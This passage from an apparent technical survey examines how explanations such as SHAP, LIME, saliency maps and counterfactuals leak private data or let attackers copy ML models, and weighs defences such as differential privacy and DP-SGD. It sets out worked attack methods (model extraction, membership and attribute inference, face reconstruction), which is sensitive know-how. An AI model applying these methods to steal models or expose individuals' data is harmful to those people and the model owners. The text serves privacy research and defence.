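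The evidence on LIME is mixed. Luo and colleagues' trained attack did hardly better than guessing on LIME explanations, with an error of 0.188. Toma and Kikuchi found that LIME leaked too, though less than Shapley values on average. But Toma (當麻), in *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, left out linear regression and got a different ranking. With 100 records, the attacker recovered 65% of features from Shapley values and 62% from LIME. With 1,600 records, the figures were 77% and 83%. Attacks on LIME seem to need more data, so LIME would offer little protection against an attacker with many records, such as a rival bank.

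### Rebuilding a face from a heat map

Suppose a school uses software that judges pupils' emotions from photographs. The school deletes the photographs but keeps each prediction with a saliency map, an image showing how much each region of the photograph affected the prediction. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an attacker who obtained such files could reconstruct the faces. The attacker submits other photographs to the same model, trains a network to reconstruct each photograph from its prediction and map, and then applies this network to the stolen files.

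The prediction alone gives little to work with when reconstructing a face, because it is only a few confidence scores, one per emotion. Two people with the same expression can get almost identical scores, so the reconstructions looked much alike from one person to the next. By contrast, a gradient map of a 128-by-128-pixel photograph has 16,384 positions, and the pattern across them can follow the outline of the eyes and mouth.

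To use that pattern, the attacker has to preserve its layout. Zhao and colleagues first flattened the map into a list of numbers, which discards information about which pixels are neighbours. They also used a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, with bypass connections that carry spatial detail to the later layers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this improved the reconstructions. Supplying a separate map for every possible emotion improved them further. A user might want those maps to see why the model did not choose a different answer, but they also reveal more about the person in the image.

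How much privacy is lost depends on what the attacker recovers. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a blurry face may still be recognisable, and that a high similarity score may mostly reflect the background. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested whether a classifier could extract sensitive information from the rebuilt images, and the maps helped with this too. The attacker in these tests trained on the other half of the same dataset, so its training data matched the target data more closely than most real attackers' data would.

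Withholding the maps reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues trained a substitute model on the attacker's own data, generated maps from it, and trained another network to guess the map from the original model's prediction. Reconstructions that used the guessed maps were better than those from predictions alone. The original model had supplied only its predictions, so the gain came from what the attacker had learned about faces in general.

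### Race and sex when the model never saw them

A bank might try to protect applicants by leaving race and sex out of its model. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal these attributes anyway, using four attribution methods and four datasets, including ones on credit and criminal justice. The attacker has similar records labelled with race and sex, obtains the model's explanations for them, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the attributions.

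They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive guesses that are right with the share of actual positives found, and has a maximum of 1. When the model's inputs included race and sex, the average scores were 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. Without those inputs, the averages were still 0.83 and 0.77.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If 70% of people belong to the group counted as positive, an attacker who puts everyone in that group gets an F1 of 0.82 without using any explanations. The comparison with other attacks is more informative. Duddu and Boutet report that their attack did better than earlier ones that used only the model's predictions, and that adding the predictions to the explanations did not improve it.

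It is less clear how the information gets into the explanation. Duddu and Boutet found almost no linear correlation between the sensitive attributes and the other features, and concluded that the model had memorised private information. Memorisation cannot fully explain the leak when race and sex were absent from both the training data and the input. In that case, the attributions are calculated from the applicant's other features, so those features must contain information about race and sex. Near-zero correlations do not rule this out, because several features together can indicate someone's sex even if none of them does so alone. Oksuz and colleagues also attribute the leak to features that act as proxies for sensitive attributes.

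In Duddu and Boutet's test without the sensitive attributes, the attacker chooses the inputs and so already knows the other features. Such an attacker could, in principle, do at least as well without the attributions by training a classifier directly on those features. Someone who has only a stolen report doesn't have the features, so the attributions do give them information about race and sex.

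### Counterfactuals and other people's records

Counterfactuals can expose the applicant's finances through simple algebra. The woman's score is twice her income minus three times her debt, in units of £10,000. Her two counterfactuals, an income of £45,000 or no debt, each give a score of exactly 6. Anyone who knows this formula can put in £45,000 as her income and find that she owes £10,000, then set the debt to zero and find that she earns £30,000.

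If the bank uses a real customer as the counterfactual, it exposes that customer too. Suppose it shows her an approved borrower who is a 41-year-old vet, earns £38,000 and owes £3,000. The vet's employer, who knows the age, job and salary, recognises the person and learns about the debt. In *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations*, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2023) call this an explanation linkage attack.

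Their remedy is to make the counterfactual k-anonymous by blurring its identifying details until at least $k$ people in the data fit them. The bank might describe the vet as "a health worker in their forties earning £30,000 to £40,000, with a debt of £3,000". The employer can then no longer tell which of the matching customers the debt belongs to, but if they all owe about the same, the employer still learns roughly what the vet owes.

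Blurring the details may make the advice false. Blurring age and job is harmless because the bank's formula doesn't use them, but it does use income. An applicant with £3,000 of debt needs an income of at least £34,500 to be approved, so only 55% of the stated income range would work. The woman could follow the explanation by raising her income to £32,000 and cutting her debt to £3,000, and still be refused. Goethals and colleagues use "pureness" to mean the share of cases covered by an explanation that lead to the promised outcome. A larger $k$ usually requires wider ranges, which tend to lower pureness. They found that anonymising only the explanations gave better results than anonymising the whole dataset first, because the bank then has to blur only the records it shows.

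## How explanations help someone copy the model

A competitor who wants to copy the bank's credit model can submit invented applications, collect the answers, and train a second model until it makes the same decisions. Explanations can make this process, called model extraction, easier because each reply then gives the competitor more information than the decision alone.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, give much the same reasons for keeping a model secret as Wachter and colleagues: to protect its commercial value, prevent gaming, and avoid leaks about the training data. An attacker with a copy can also practice other attacks on it as often as they like without the bank noticing. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that is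 as accurate as the original, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants one that agrees with the original, mistakes included. An equally accurate copy can still disagree with the original often. If the bank's model and the copy are each right about 85% of applicants but wrong about different ones, they agree on only 70%.

Copying a model can be benign. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that credit applicants could pool their results and use a copy of the model to estimate their chances before applying. This would help them because applying for credit can lower a credit score.

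### Two ways to give away a linear model

Suppose that the bank returns a probability of approval, $p$, from a model with $d$ features:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. An attacker can invert the curve to get $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$, so each probability gives one linear equation in $w$ and $b$. Finding the $d$ weights and the constant takes $d+1$ well-chosen queries.

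An attacker who receives a gradient needs only one query. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, and the attacker knows $p$. For the woman the bank refused, $p$ is 0.047 and the gradient is (0.090, −0.136). Dividing the gradient by $0.047 \times 0.953$ gives weights of approximately (2, −3). Her income of 3 and debt of 1 then contribute 3 points, while $\log\frac{0.047}{0.953}$ is about −3, so the constant must be about −6, which is the bank's cut-off with the sign reversed. The reduction in queries grows with the number of features. For a similar model that has no constant and takes 784-pixel images as input, Milli and colleagues count one query with a gradient and 784 without one.

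A counterfactual can be just as revealing. Suppose another lender rates applicants on two scales, $z_1$ and $z_2$, refuses an applicant at (2, 1), and tells her that the nearest successful case is (3, 3). If this really is the nearest point by straight-line distance, the line from her to it meets the decision boundary at a right angle. At any other angle, sliding a little way along the boundary would lead to a closer point. The boundary therefore passes through (3, 3) at a right angle to the direction (1, 2), so its equation is

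$$z_1 + 2z_2 = 9.$$

The competitor can now predict every decision this lender will make. If the lender had told her to raise only $z_1$, to 7, she would have learned a point on the boundary but not its slope.

Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle, so on a curved boundary each nearest counterfactual reveals the boundary's position and direction at one point. They also allow for lenders that explain only refusals. If a linear model refuses a share $v$ of all possible inputs, $n$ random queries recover it with probability $1-(1-v)^n$. For a lender that refuses 30%, the chance is 30% with one query and 83% with five.

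### Gradients of neural networks

A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, but the changes themselves reveal its weights. Milli and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each unit outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and a steadily rising value on the other. Between these boundaries the gradient is constant, and crossing the boundary of unit $i$ changes it by exactly $w_i A_i$. If the gradient is (1, 0) at one point and (1, 3) a tiny step further on, the unit that switched on or off between them has the weights (0, 3) or (0, −3). The attack uses this as follows:

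1. Choose a random line through the input space.
2. Compare gradients along the line, halving the interval each time, until two very close points have different gradients.
3. Record the difference, and continue along the line until every hidden unit has turned up.
4. Query the network's output at $2h$ more points and solve the resulting equations for the missing signs.

This takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries, however many inputs the network has. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of $d \times h$ queries, because each output is one number, while a gradient is $d$ numbers. The proof requires exact gradients. It also requires linearly independent weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs, and it does not cover deeper networks.

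For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when it received only predictions. This accuracy measures how often the copy classified digits correctly, not how often it agreed with the original. Ten gradients also contain at least 7,840 numbers, so the attacker received more information than the query count suggests. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, gradients reduced the queries needed to copy the same kind of network from 10,000 to 100. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold, and they helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

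In most of these tests the attacker had suitable images to submit. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, studied an attacker who has none, as might happen with a model trained on medical records. Such an attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into inputs, to find inputs on which the copy $\hat f$ and the original $f$ disagree. Improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement $L$ changes with the input:

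$$\nabla_x L = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} + \nabla_x \hat f(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat f}$$

The attacker can calculate everything here except $\nabla_x f(x)$, which a gradient explanation supplies. Without the explanation, the attacker has to estimate this gradient by querying the model with slightly altered inputs.

With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 92.3% accuracy using gradients and 80.6% without them. Using gradients saved only one query in seven in each round of training, so most of the gain must have come from replacing a rough estimate of the gradient with its exact value. Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a later version of the study, the attack with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to match what the older method achieved with 20 million. A service might still notice that many queries. Miura and colleagues also restarted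 runs in which the copy had failed to learn, and a real attacker would need extra queries for those failed runs.

The gains look smaller when researchers vary only the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues single out the DTMEA attack as a cleaner test of this than most. The attack trains a copy to reproduce the original model's explanations as well as its predictions. Using the explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

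### Counterfactuals as training data

Real services rarely return the exact nearest counterfactual, but an attacker can still train a copy on approximate ones. Aïvodji and colleagues labelled each counterfactual with its outcome and added it to the copy's training data. Every query then supplies one example from each side of the boundary, even if the original model approves very few people.

They tested the attack on a neural network trained on the Adult income data, with 1,000 queries. The copy agreed with the original on 94–95% of cases when the attacker had similar records, and on about 93% when the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. An attacker who had neither and submitted random values still reached 84–86% agreement. A copy trained on predictions alone reached 81% agreement with 8,059 queries, but it was only 76% accurate, about what it would have scored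 by assigning everybody the lower income. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the counterfactuals added.

The copy agreed with the original model more often when the service returned three, five or seven counterfactuals for each query, and more often still when those counterfactuals were more varied. Wachter and colleagues recommended variety to help applicants, but it also helps an attacker copy the model. The attack would be hard to spot, because the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and spread them over many accounts.

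Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples causes a problem that *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) calls decision boundary shift. A model trained on two examples tends to put its boundary halfway between them. The midpoint between the refused applicant at (2, 1) and the successful case at (3, 3) is (2.5, 2), so the copy would approve anyone with $z_1 + 2z_2$ above 6.5, although the lender requires 9. More queries reduce the error but make the attack more expensive.

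DualCF solves this by requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. Suppose the lender's counterfactuals go slightly past the boundary, and the first reply is (3.1, 3.2). The attacker submits this as a new application and asks what would get it refused, and the lender returns (2.9, 2.8). The midpoint of the two replies is (3, 3), and the line between them has direction (1, 2). Together, these give the correct boundary again. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy any linear model. When they attacked neural networks trained on two synthetic and three real datasets, DualCF produced the best copies when queries were few, and its lead shrank as the number of queries grew.

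A bank can block DualCF by explaining only refusals, as most lenders would anyway. Dissanayake and Dutta therefore designed an attack that needs only those explanations. During training, it penalises the copy for giving a counterfactual an approval probability below 0.5, but not above it. This pulls the copy's boundary towards the counterfactuals instead of leaving it halfway. With 400 queries, the copy's agreement with the original model on four real datasets rose from 89–92% under the method of Aïvodji and colleagues to 94–99%.

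They also worked out how the number of queries depends on the number of features. Each nearest counterfactual gives a flat surface touching the boundary, and together these surfaces enclose the approved region in a many-sided shape called a polytope. If the region is smooth and convex (without dents), the share of inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features, 32 times as many with 11, and about 2,000 times as many with the 23 features of the HELOC credit data. This sounds reassuring for the bank, but the formula counts errors over every possible input, including combinations that no applicant has. On real HELOC records, the trained copy reached 96% agreement with 400 queries.

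### Recovering a decision tree exactly

An attacker can copy a decision tree's behavior exactly. The nearest counterfactual lies right at one of the tree's thresholds, and Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this to recover the tree's decision for every possible input.

In their example, two features each run from 0 to 1. The attacker queries the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The attacker cuts the square there and asks for the nearest counterfactual within each half. In the upper half, this reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature. When a rectangle contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, so the attacker can stop searching it. By the end, the attacker has a copy of the tree and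 knows that it is exact.

The method also works on random forests, because a single larger tree can reproduce a forest's decisions. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature, so ten features with five thresholds each could require around ten million queries. In the experiments, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack that works only if the service reveals which branch each query ends in.

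The attack requires the service to find the exact nearest counterfactual within a box that the attacker chooses, and to confirm when there is none. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely meet these conditions. The result is therefore better evidence of what a perfect counterfactual service would reveal than of the risk from existing services.

Khouna and colleagues also found that DualCF and the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues made better copies from approximate counterfactuals, generated by a popular tool called DiCE, than from exact ones. They attribute this to DiCE's counterfactuals being more varied and not always lying next to the boundary.

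### Rankings that add nothing

*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) uses feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP to choose its next queries, although these do not directly mark a point on the boundary. The attacker starts with a few records, changes the features ranked highest in the explanation, submits the altered records, and repeats. The attacker then trains a copy on all the replies. Oksuz and colleagues report that 100 queries were enough to closely copy a logistic regression for breast cancer, but that the attack failed with pixel-level explanations of images.

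An attack of this kind can succeed without help from the explanations. Magara and colleagues tested the explanations' effect on 30 combinations of six tabular datasets and five types of model. They replaced the ranking with a random choice of features and kept the rest of the attack the same. On average, using the ranking instead of random features lowered agreement by 0.16 percentage points for SHAP and 0.64 for LIME, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Results varied widely across combinations. On a mushroom dataset, the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression. Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which models the ranking would help copy.

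Unlike SHAP, LIME also reports the range that a feature's value falls in. By default it divides each numerical feature into four ranges, so it might place the applicant's income between £22,000 and £31,000. An attacker can then try incomes just outside that range instead of changing the income by a fixed amount. Doing so raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by 41 in the best case.

But these edges are quartiles of the background data that the bank gave to LIME, so they would be the same whatever model the bank used. A competitor can calculate similar ones from its own customers' data. Magara and colleagues tried this in the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, and the attacker's own edges worked about as well as the service's. On a dataset of 17 crops, one record of each crop was enough to calculate the edges. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points,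 only when the attacker had records from fewer than half of the classes.

An attacker using random features and edges of its own making reached an average agreement of 76.8%, against 76.3% for AUTOLYCUS with LIME's full explanations, so the marginal leakage was about zero. Withholding the edges cut AUTOLYCUS to 69.6%, but this defence would not affect CUTPURSE, which reached 80.1% without requesting any explanations. CUTPURSE adds a wider search and looks for the boundary between differently classified records.

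This is the best evidence that explanations can be harmless to a model's secrecy, but it covers a narrow case. Magara and colleagues tested only tabular data and default LIME and SHAP settings. Their attacker received probabilities, had some realistic records, and trained a copy of the same type as the original. They used the rankings only to choose which features to change. A SHAP report that doesn't help one attack can still reveal the whole model to another. AUTOLYCUS uses only SHAP's ranking and ignores the exact values, but in the earlier example of the lender with the stolen report, those values revealed every weight of a linear model after two applications.

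### What the attacker needs from an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe, and that with gradients the risk depends on how well the explanation preserves the signal the attack needs. The evidence on counterfactuals and attributions fits the same rule. More informative or more faithful explanations therefore do not always leak more. A competitor may learn nothing new from a perfectly faithful statement that income mattered most to a credit decision. LIME's edges helped the attacker even though they did not describe the model at all.

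A defense against one attack may do nothing against another. SmoothGrad defeated the simple membership attack by Shokri and colleagues, but Milli and colleagues found that it made practically no difference to an attacker copying the model. The membership attack relied on small differences in the gradient's size, whereas copying requires only the general slope, which probably survives SmoothGrad's averaging. The effect on copying also varies by task. Oksuz and colleagues report that in the later MEGEX experiments, smoothed gradients remained useful to the attacker on two image datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

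A method can also protect the model while exposing the people in its training data. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six ways of generating counterfactuals on HELOC. After 200 queries, the copied model agreed with the original on 95% or 96% of real records for five of the methods, but on only 82% for CCHVAE. CCHVAE's counterfactuals often lie well inside the approved region, so they are a poor guide to the boundary. Yet in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, CCHVAE on HELOC leaked more about who was in the training data than any other combination of method and dataset. A bank that chose CCHVAE to keep competitors from copying its model could have made it easier to find out who its borrowers were.

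## Protecting personal data while still explaining

SmoothGrad explanations seemed to protect training data until researchers built a better attack, and a bank that chooses explanations for their resistance to known attacks could get the same surprise. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It applies to a procedure $M$ that uses people's records and includes some randomness, such as a training run with added noise. $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's record and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

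$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller epsilon ($\varepsilon$) means stronger privacy, and delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000. At an epsilon of 0.1, one borrower's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from delta, because $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105.

This limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that lead an attacker to call a certain borrower a member. The probability of $S$ is the attacker's true-positive rate if the borrower's record was in the training data, and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. The true-positive rate can therefore be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most about 0.27% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 0.74% at $\varepsilon = 2$. At $\varepsilon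 = 8$ the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the guarantee would allow the attacker to find nearly every member.

### Where the guarantee stops

Under the post-processing rule, a private result stays private whatever anyone computes from it, as long as they don't go back to the original data. If the bank trains its model privately, it can calculate gradients from the finished model for millions of applicants, and these will reveal no more about the earlier borrowers than the privacy guarantee allows.

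The rule does not protect the applicants themselves. A thief can still work out the woman's income from her SHAP report, no matter how privately the bank trained the model. Oksuz and colleagues say that formally protecting her would require a separate definition of how much the explained record may affect the explanation. The ordinary definition would be too strict because it would require her explanation to be almost as likely for an applicant with any other income and debt, so the explanation could tell her very little about her own case.

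Private training also does not protect other records that the bank takes straight from its files to build the explanation, such as SHAP's comparison group or real customers shown as counterfactuals. It does not stop a competitor from copying the model either, since the privacy guarantee would still hold if the bank published every weight.

### Why local explanations need so much noise

To release a number privately, the bank can add Laplace noise, which is random, centred on zero, and has an average size called its scale. The scale has to equal the most that one record could change the number, divided by epsilon. If the number is the mean of $n$ values between 0 and 1, one record can change it by at most $1/n$, so the scale is

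$$b = \frac{1}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that 30% of borrowers like her defaulted, and uses an epsilon of 0.1. With 10,000 such borrowers, the noise scale is 0.001, and the published figure will typically be off by a tenth of a percentage point. With 100, the scale is 0.1, so the typical error is 10 points, and more than a third of the time it will be larger. A local explanation depends on the few records similar to the applicant's, so noise distorts it more than a description of the whole model. Applicants with unusual finances have the fewest similar records, so they would get the least accurate explanations.

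The noise also depends on the type of explanation. Ferry and colleagues describe private versions of Quantitative Input Influence, a family of measures based on Shapley values. One record usually changes these measures very little, so the noise reduces their accuracy only slightly on average. But a few measures are so sensitive to single records that the noise could make them useless.

Privacy losses also add up. If the bank consults its records afresh for each explanation, 1,000 explanations at an epsilon of 0.1 could use up a total of 100, which guarantees practically nothing. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) proposes a way to spend less. Its explanations are local linear models like LIME's, but the data used to fit them may be private. The basic algorithm works as follows:

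1. Start with a guess at the linear model's weights.
2. Calculate from the private records how to change the weights so that the linear model imitates the original better.
3. Add random noise to that change, then apply it.
4. Repeat until the imitation is good enough.

Every repetition uses up some of the privacy budget, the total epsilon that the bank allows. The paper's main algorithm therefore uses past explanations to choose a better starting guess, which reduces the number of repetitions. Reusing these explanations takes nothing from the budget, because they are already private. Another version of the algorithm produces new explanations without using any more of the budget.

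Ferry and colleagues report that these explanations still got worse as privacy became stricter, on tabular, text and image data. Patel and colleagues found that private training also makes the explanations use more of the privacy budget, because the randomness in a private model's decision boundary slows down the fitting. A bank that wants to protect both its training data and its reference data therefore needs a larger privacy budget than the sum of what each would need alone.

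### Training the model privately

The usual method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training calculates, for each record in a small batch, how the model's parameters should change to reduce its error on that record, and then applies the average change. DP-SGD first limits each record's contribution $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and then adds noise in proportion to $C$:

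$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of records in the batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The limit keeps an unusual borrower's record from changing the model a great deal, and the noise hides the record's remaining influence.

In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju tested a variant of this method against their own membership attacks. They took image classifiers that others had trained on public photographs and trained them further on new datasets, with and without privacy protection. Their strongest attack adds up the absolute values in an attribution and compares the total with shadow models' totals for the same image. The table shows the share of members this attack found while wrongly flagging 0.1% of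 non-members. The attributions used here multiply each pixel by its gradient. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Epsilon | Most that the guarantee allows | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Model accuracy, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | All | 9.0% | 96.1% | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| 8 | Nearly all | 0.40% | 96.6% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
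| 2 | 0.74% | 0.19% | 96.5% | 80.9% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.19% | 96.2% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

Private training did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a little noise improved it on CIFAR-100. The ordinary CIFAR-100 model had overfitted, scoring 98.7% on its training images, and the noise reduced the overfitting. On SVHN, accuracy fell at every privacy level. Starting from a model pretrained on images probably limited the loss of accuracy, but the privacy guarantee covers only the images used in the later training.

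At an epsilon of 8, the attack found only 0.4% of members, although the privacy guarantee would have allowed it to find nearly all of them. This is good evidence that this attack fails, but a better one might succeed. Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the explanations were still good.

### What happens to the explanations

Several other studies did measure this, and most found some damage. Ferry and colleagues describe one that tested saliency maps for ordinary and medical images. As privacy became stricter, the maps became less faithful because the highlighted regions accounted for less of the model's decision. Oksuz and colleagues report that in membership experiments by Liu and colleagues, practical settings of DP-SGD weakened the attacks but could substantially damage both the classifier and its explanations.

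Noise can also make advice to applicants wrong. Suppose the bank decides with its exact formula but generates advice from a noisy copy in which the weight on income is 2.2 instead of 2. The bank would tell the woman that she needs an income of about £41,000. If she reached it, the bank would still refuse her, because the real formula requires £45,000. For support vector machines, a type of classifier, Ferry and colleagues describe a way to choose counterfactuals that will probably work despite the noise. These counterfactuals involve larger changes as privacy becomes stricter, so some applicants would be advised to do more than the decision requires.

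By contrast, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanations Leak* that private training hardly affected counterfactuals. They trained some neural networks to predict from EEG recordings with 14 features whether a person's eyes are open, and others to predict from 529 features, mostly Wi-Fi signals, which building a person is in. On the EEG data, the average distance from a case to its counterfactual stayed between 5.8 and 6.2 at every privacy level. On the Wi-Fi data, counterfactuals changed somewhat at the strictest privacy level.

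Distance is a limited measure of a counterfactual's quality, though. At an epsilon of 1, accuracy on the Wi-Fi data fell from 100% to 40%. A nearby counterfactual for such a model may correctly describe how to change its answer, but that answer will usually be wrong.

### Counterfactuals that bypass private training

This is also the study in which counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack on EEG data from 58% to 77%. The table compares that result with the same attack on privately trained models:

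| Training | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| Private, epsilon 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| Private, epsilon 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| Private, epsilon 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| Private, epsilon 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

At an epsilon of 3, the attack with counterfactuals did slightly better than it had against the ordinary model. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can substantially undermine the protection of private training. This is consistent with the post-processing rule, because their counterfactual generator used the training data itself, so the model's privacy guarantee didn't cover the counterfactuals.

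The lowest figures in the table don't show strong privacy either. If an attack answers a yes-or-no question correctly 26% of the time, reversing every answer would make it correct 74% of the time, though a real attacker might not know to do this. The size of the increase is therefore hard to interpret, but the results suggest that counterfactuals revealed information that private training had not protected. A bank could avoid this by using only the private model to generate counterfactuals, or by making the generator private as well. Ferry and colleagues describe a private generator that learns a noisy typical example of each class and builds counterfactuals from those examples.

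Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried training on fewer people. In active learning, training starts with a small sample and repeatedly adds the records that the current model is least sure about. On the Wi-Fi data, a tenth of the records was enough to keep accuracy at 100%, and the model cannot memorise records it isn't trained on. But the chosen records may well belong to unusual people, who tend to be the most exposed. Combining active learning with private training didn't solve the problem. On the EEG data, at an epsilon of 10, 56% of members stayed hidden from the attack without counterfactuals and only 9% with them.

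### Cheaper defences and how to read them

Private training requires the bank to retrain its model and often costs accuracy. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested defences that change only the explanation. They covered 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. Five of the methods have no settings to adjust, so the team altered their scores in three steps:

1. Clipping: replace extreme scores with a fixed maximum or minimum.
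2. Masking: set weak scores to zero.
3. Noise: add a random amount to each score.

If the bank clipped its SHAP scores at −1.5, the woman's scores of −2 for income and −1.5 for debt would both be −1.5, and she could no longer see that her income counted for more. For the other ten methods, the team searched for settings that leaked less. LIME and SHAP, for example, divide an image into segments and score each one. Using fewer segments reduces the leak but makes the explanation coarser.

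Ben Hmida and colleagues report that these defences cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of utility of at most 3.3%. This sounds like a very good bargain, but "utility" here means stability, or how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They measured the largest such change,

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \lVert E(x + \delta) - E(x) \rVert$$

where $E(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, $\delta$ is now a small change to the input, and $r$ is the largest change allowed. They had also considered infidelity, which compares an explanation with the model's behaviour, but its values ranged from tens to tens of thousands depending on the explanation method.

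The 3.3% figure doesn't show that the explanations stayed faithful or useful, because an explanation can be stable without being either. A blank heat map, for example, would get a perfect stability score because it never changes. In one test on traffic signs, clipping and masking made saliency maps 15% less stable than the originals, but adding noise as well made them 89% more stable, which counts as a large improvement by this measure.

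The leakage figures need similar care. The defence cut leakage on CIFAR-100 by more than half for Anchors, a method that finds the parts of an image sufficient to fix the prediction, but the attack still found 20% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The attack results may also overstate the leak. When the team trained the attack on members and non-members from the same source, it found at most about 0.5% of CIFAR-10 members. It became much stronger when they took the non-members from a different distribution, so it may partly have learned to tell two sets of images apart.

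Ben Hmida and colleagues say that their defences offer no formal guarantee. The search chose settings that defeated the team's own attack, but another attack could use information that this one ignored. Attackers can also adapt to the defence. If the service adds fresh noise to every reply, an attacker can reduce the noise to a tenth by requesting the same explanation 100 times and averaging the replies.

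Private training did about as well as these defences on many of the 15 methods, but it barely helped with ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing representative examples from a dataset. On CIFAR-10, private training reduced the share of members found only from 14.9% to 13.8%, whereas changing ProtoDash's settings reduced it to zero. Private training's small effect is unsurprising because the post-processing rule doesn't cover examples taken straight from the data.

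A defence can also fail because it protects only one of a model's outputs. MemGuard slightly alters a model's confidence scores to confuse membership attacks, but it does not change the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, where guessing gives 0.5. Protecting only the explanations would also leave the scores open to attack. A service that returns scores and explanations has to test its defences against an attacker who uses both.

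### Five ways to obtain an explanation

How well a defence can work also depends on how the attacker gets the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways this can happen and match each with the measures that can prevent it.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Example | What can close the route |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | An employer submits a job applicant's details to the bank | Less detailed or altered explanations, and query limits tied to verified identities |
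| The attacker derives it | The attacker imitates the model from its predictions and explains the imitation | Protecting the predictions and making the model harder to imitate |
| Another person's report leaks | A thief steals the woman's SHAP report | Encryption, restricted access, access logs and early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | A developer calculates how much each training record influenced the model | Restricting access to the model, the training data and audit tools |
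| The owner publishes a description of the whole model | The bank puts a surrogate tree on its website | Testing for leaks before publication |

Switching off the explanation service blocks only the first route. Query limits also help block that route, except when attackers use many accounts or need only one query per person.

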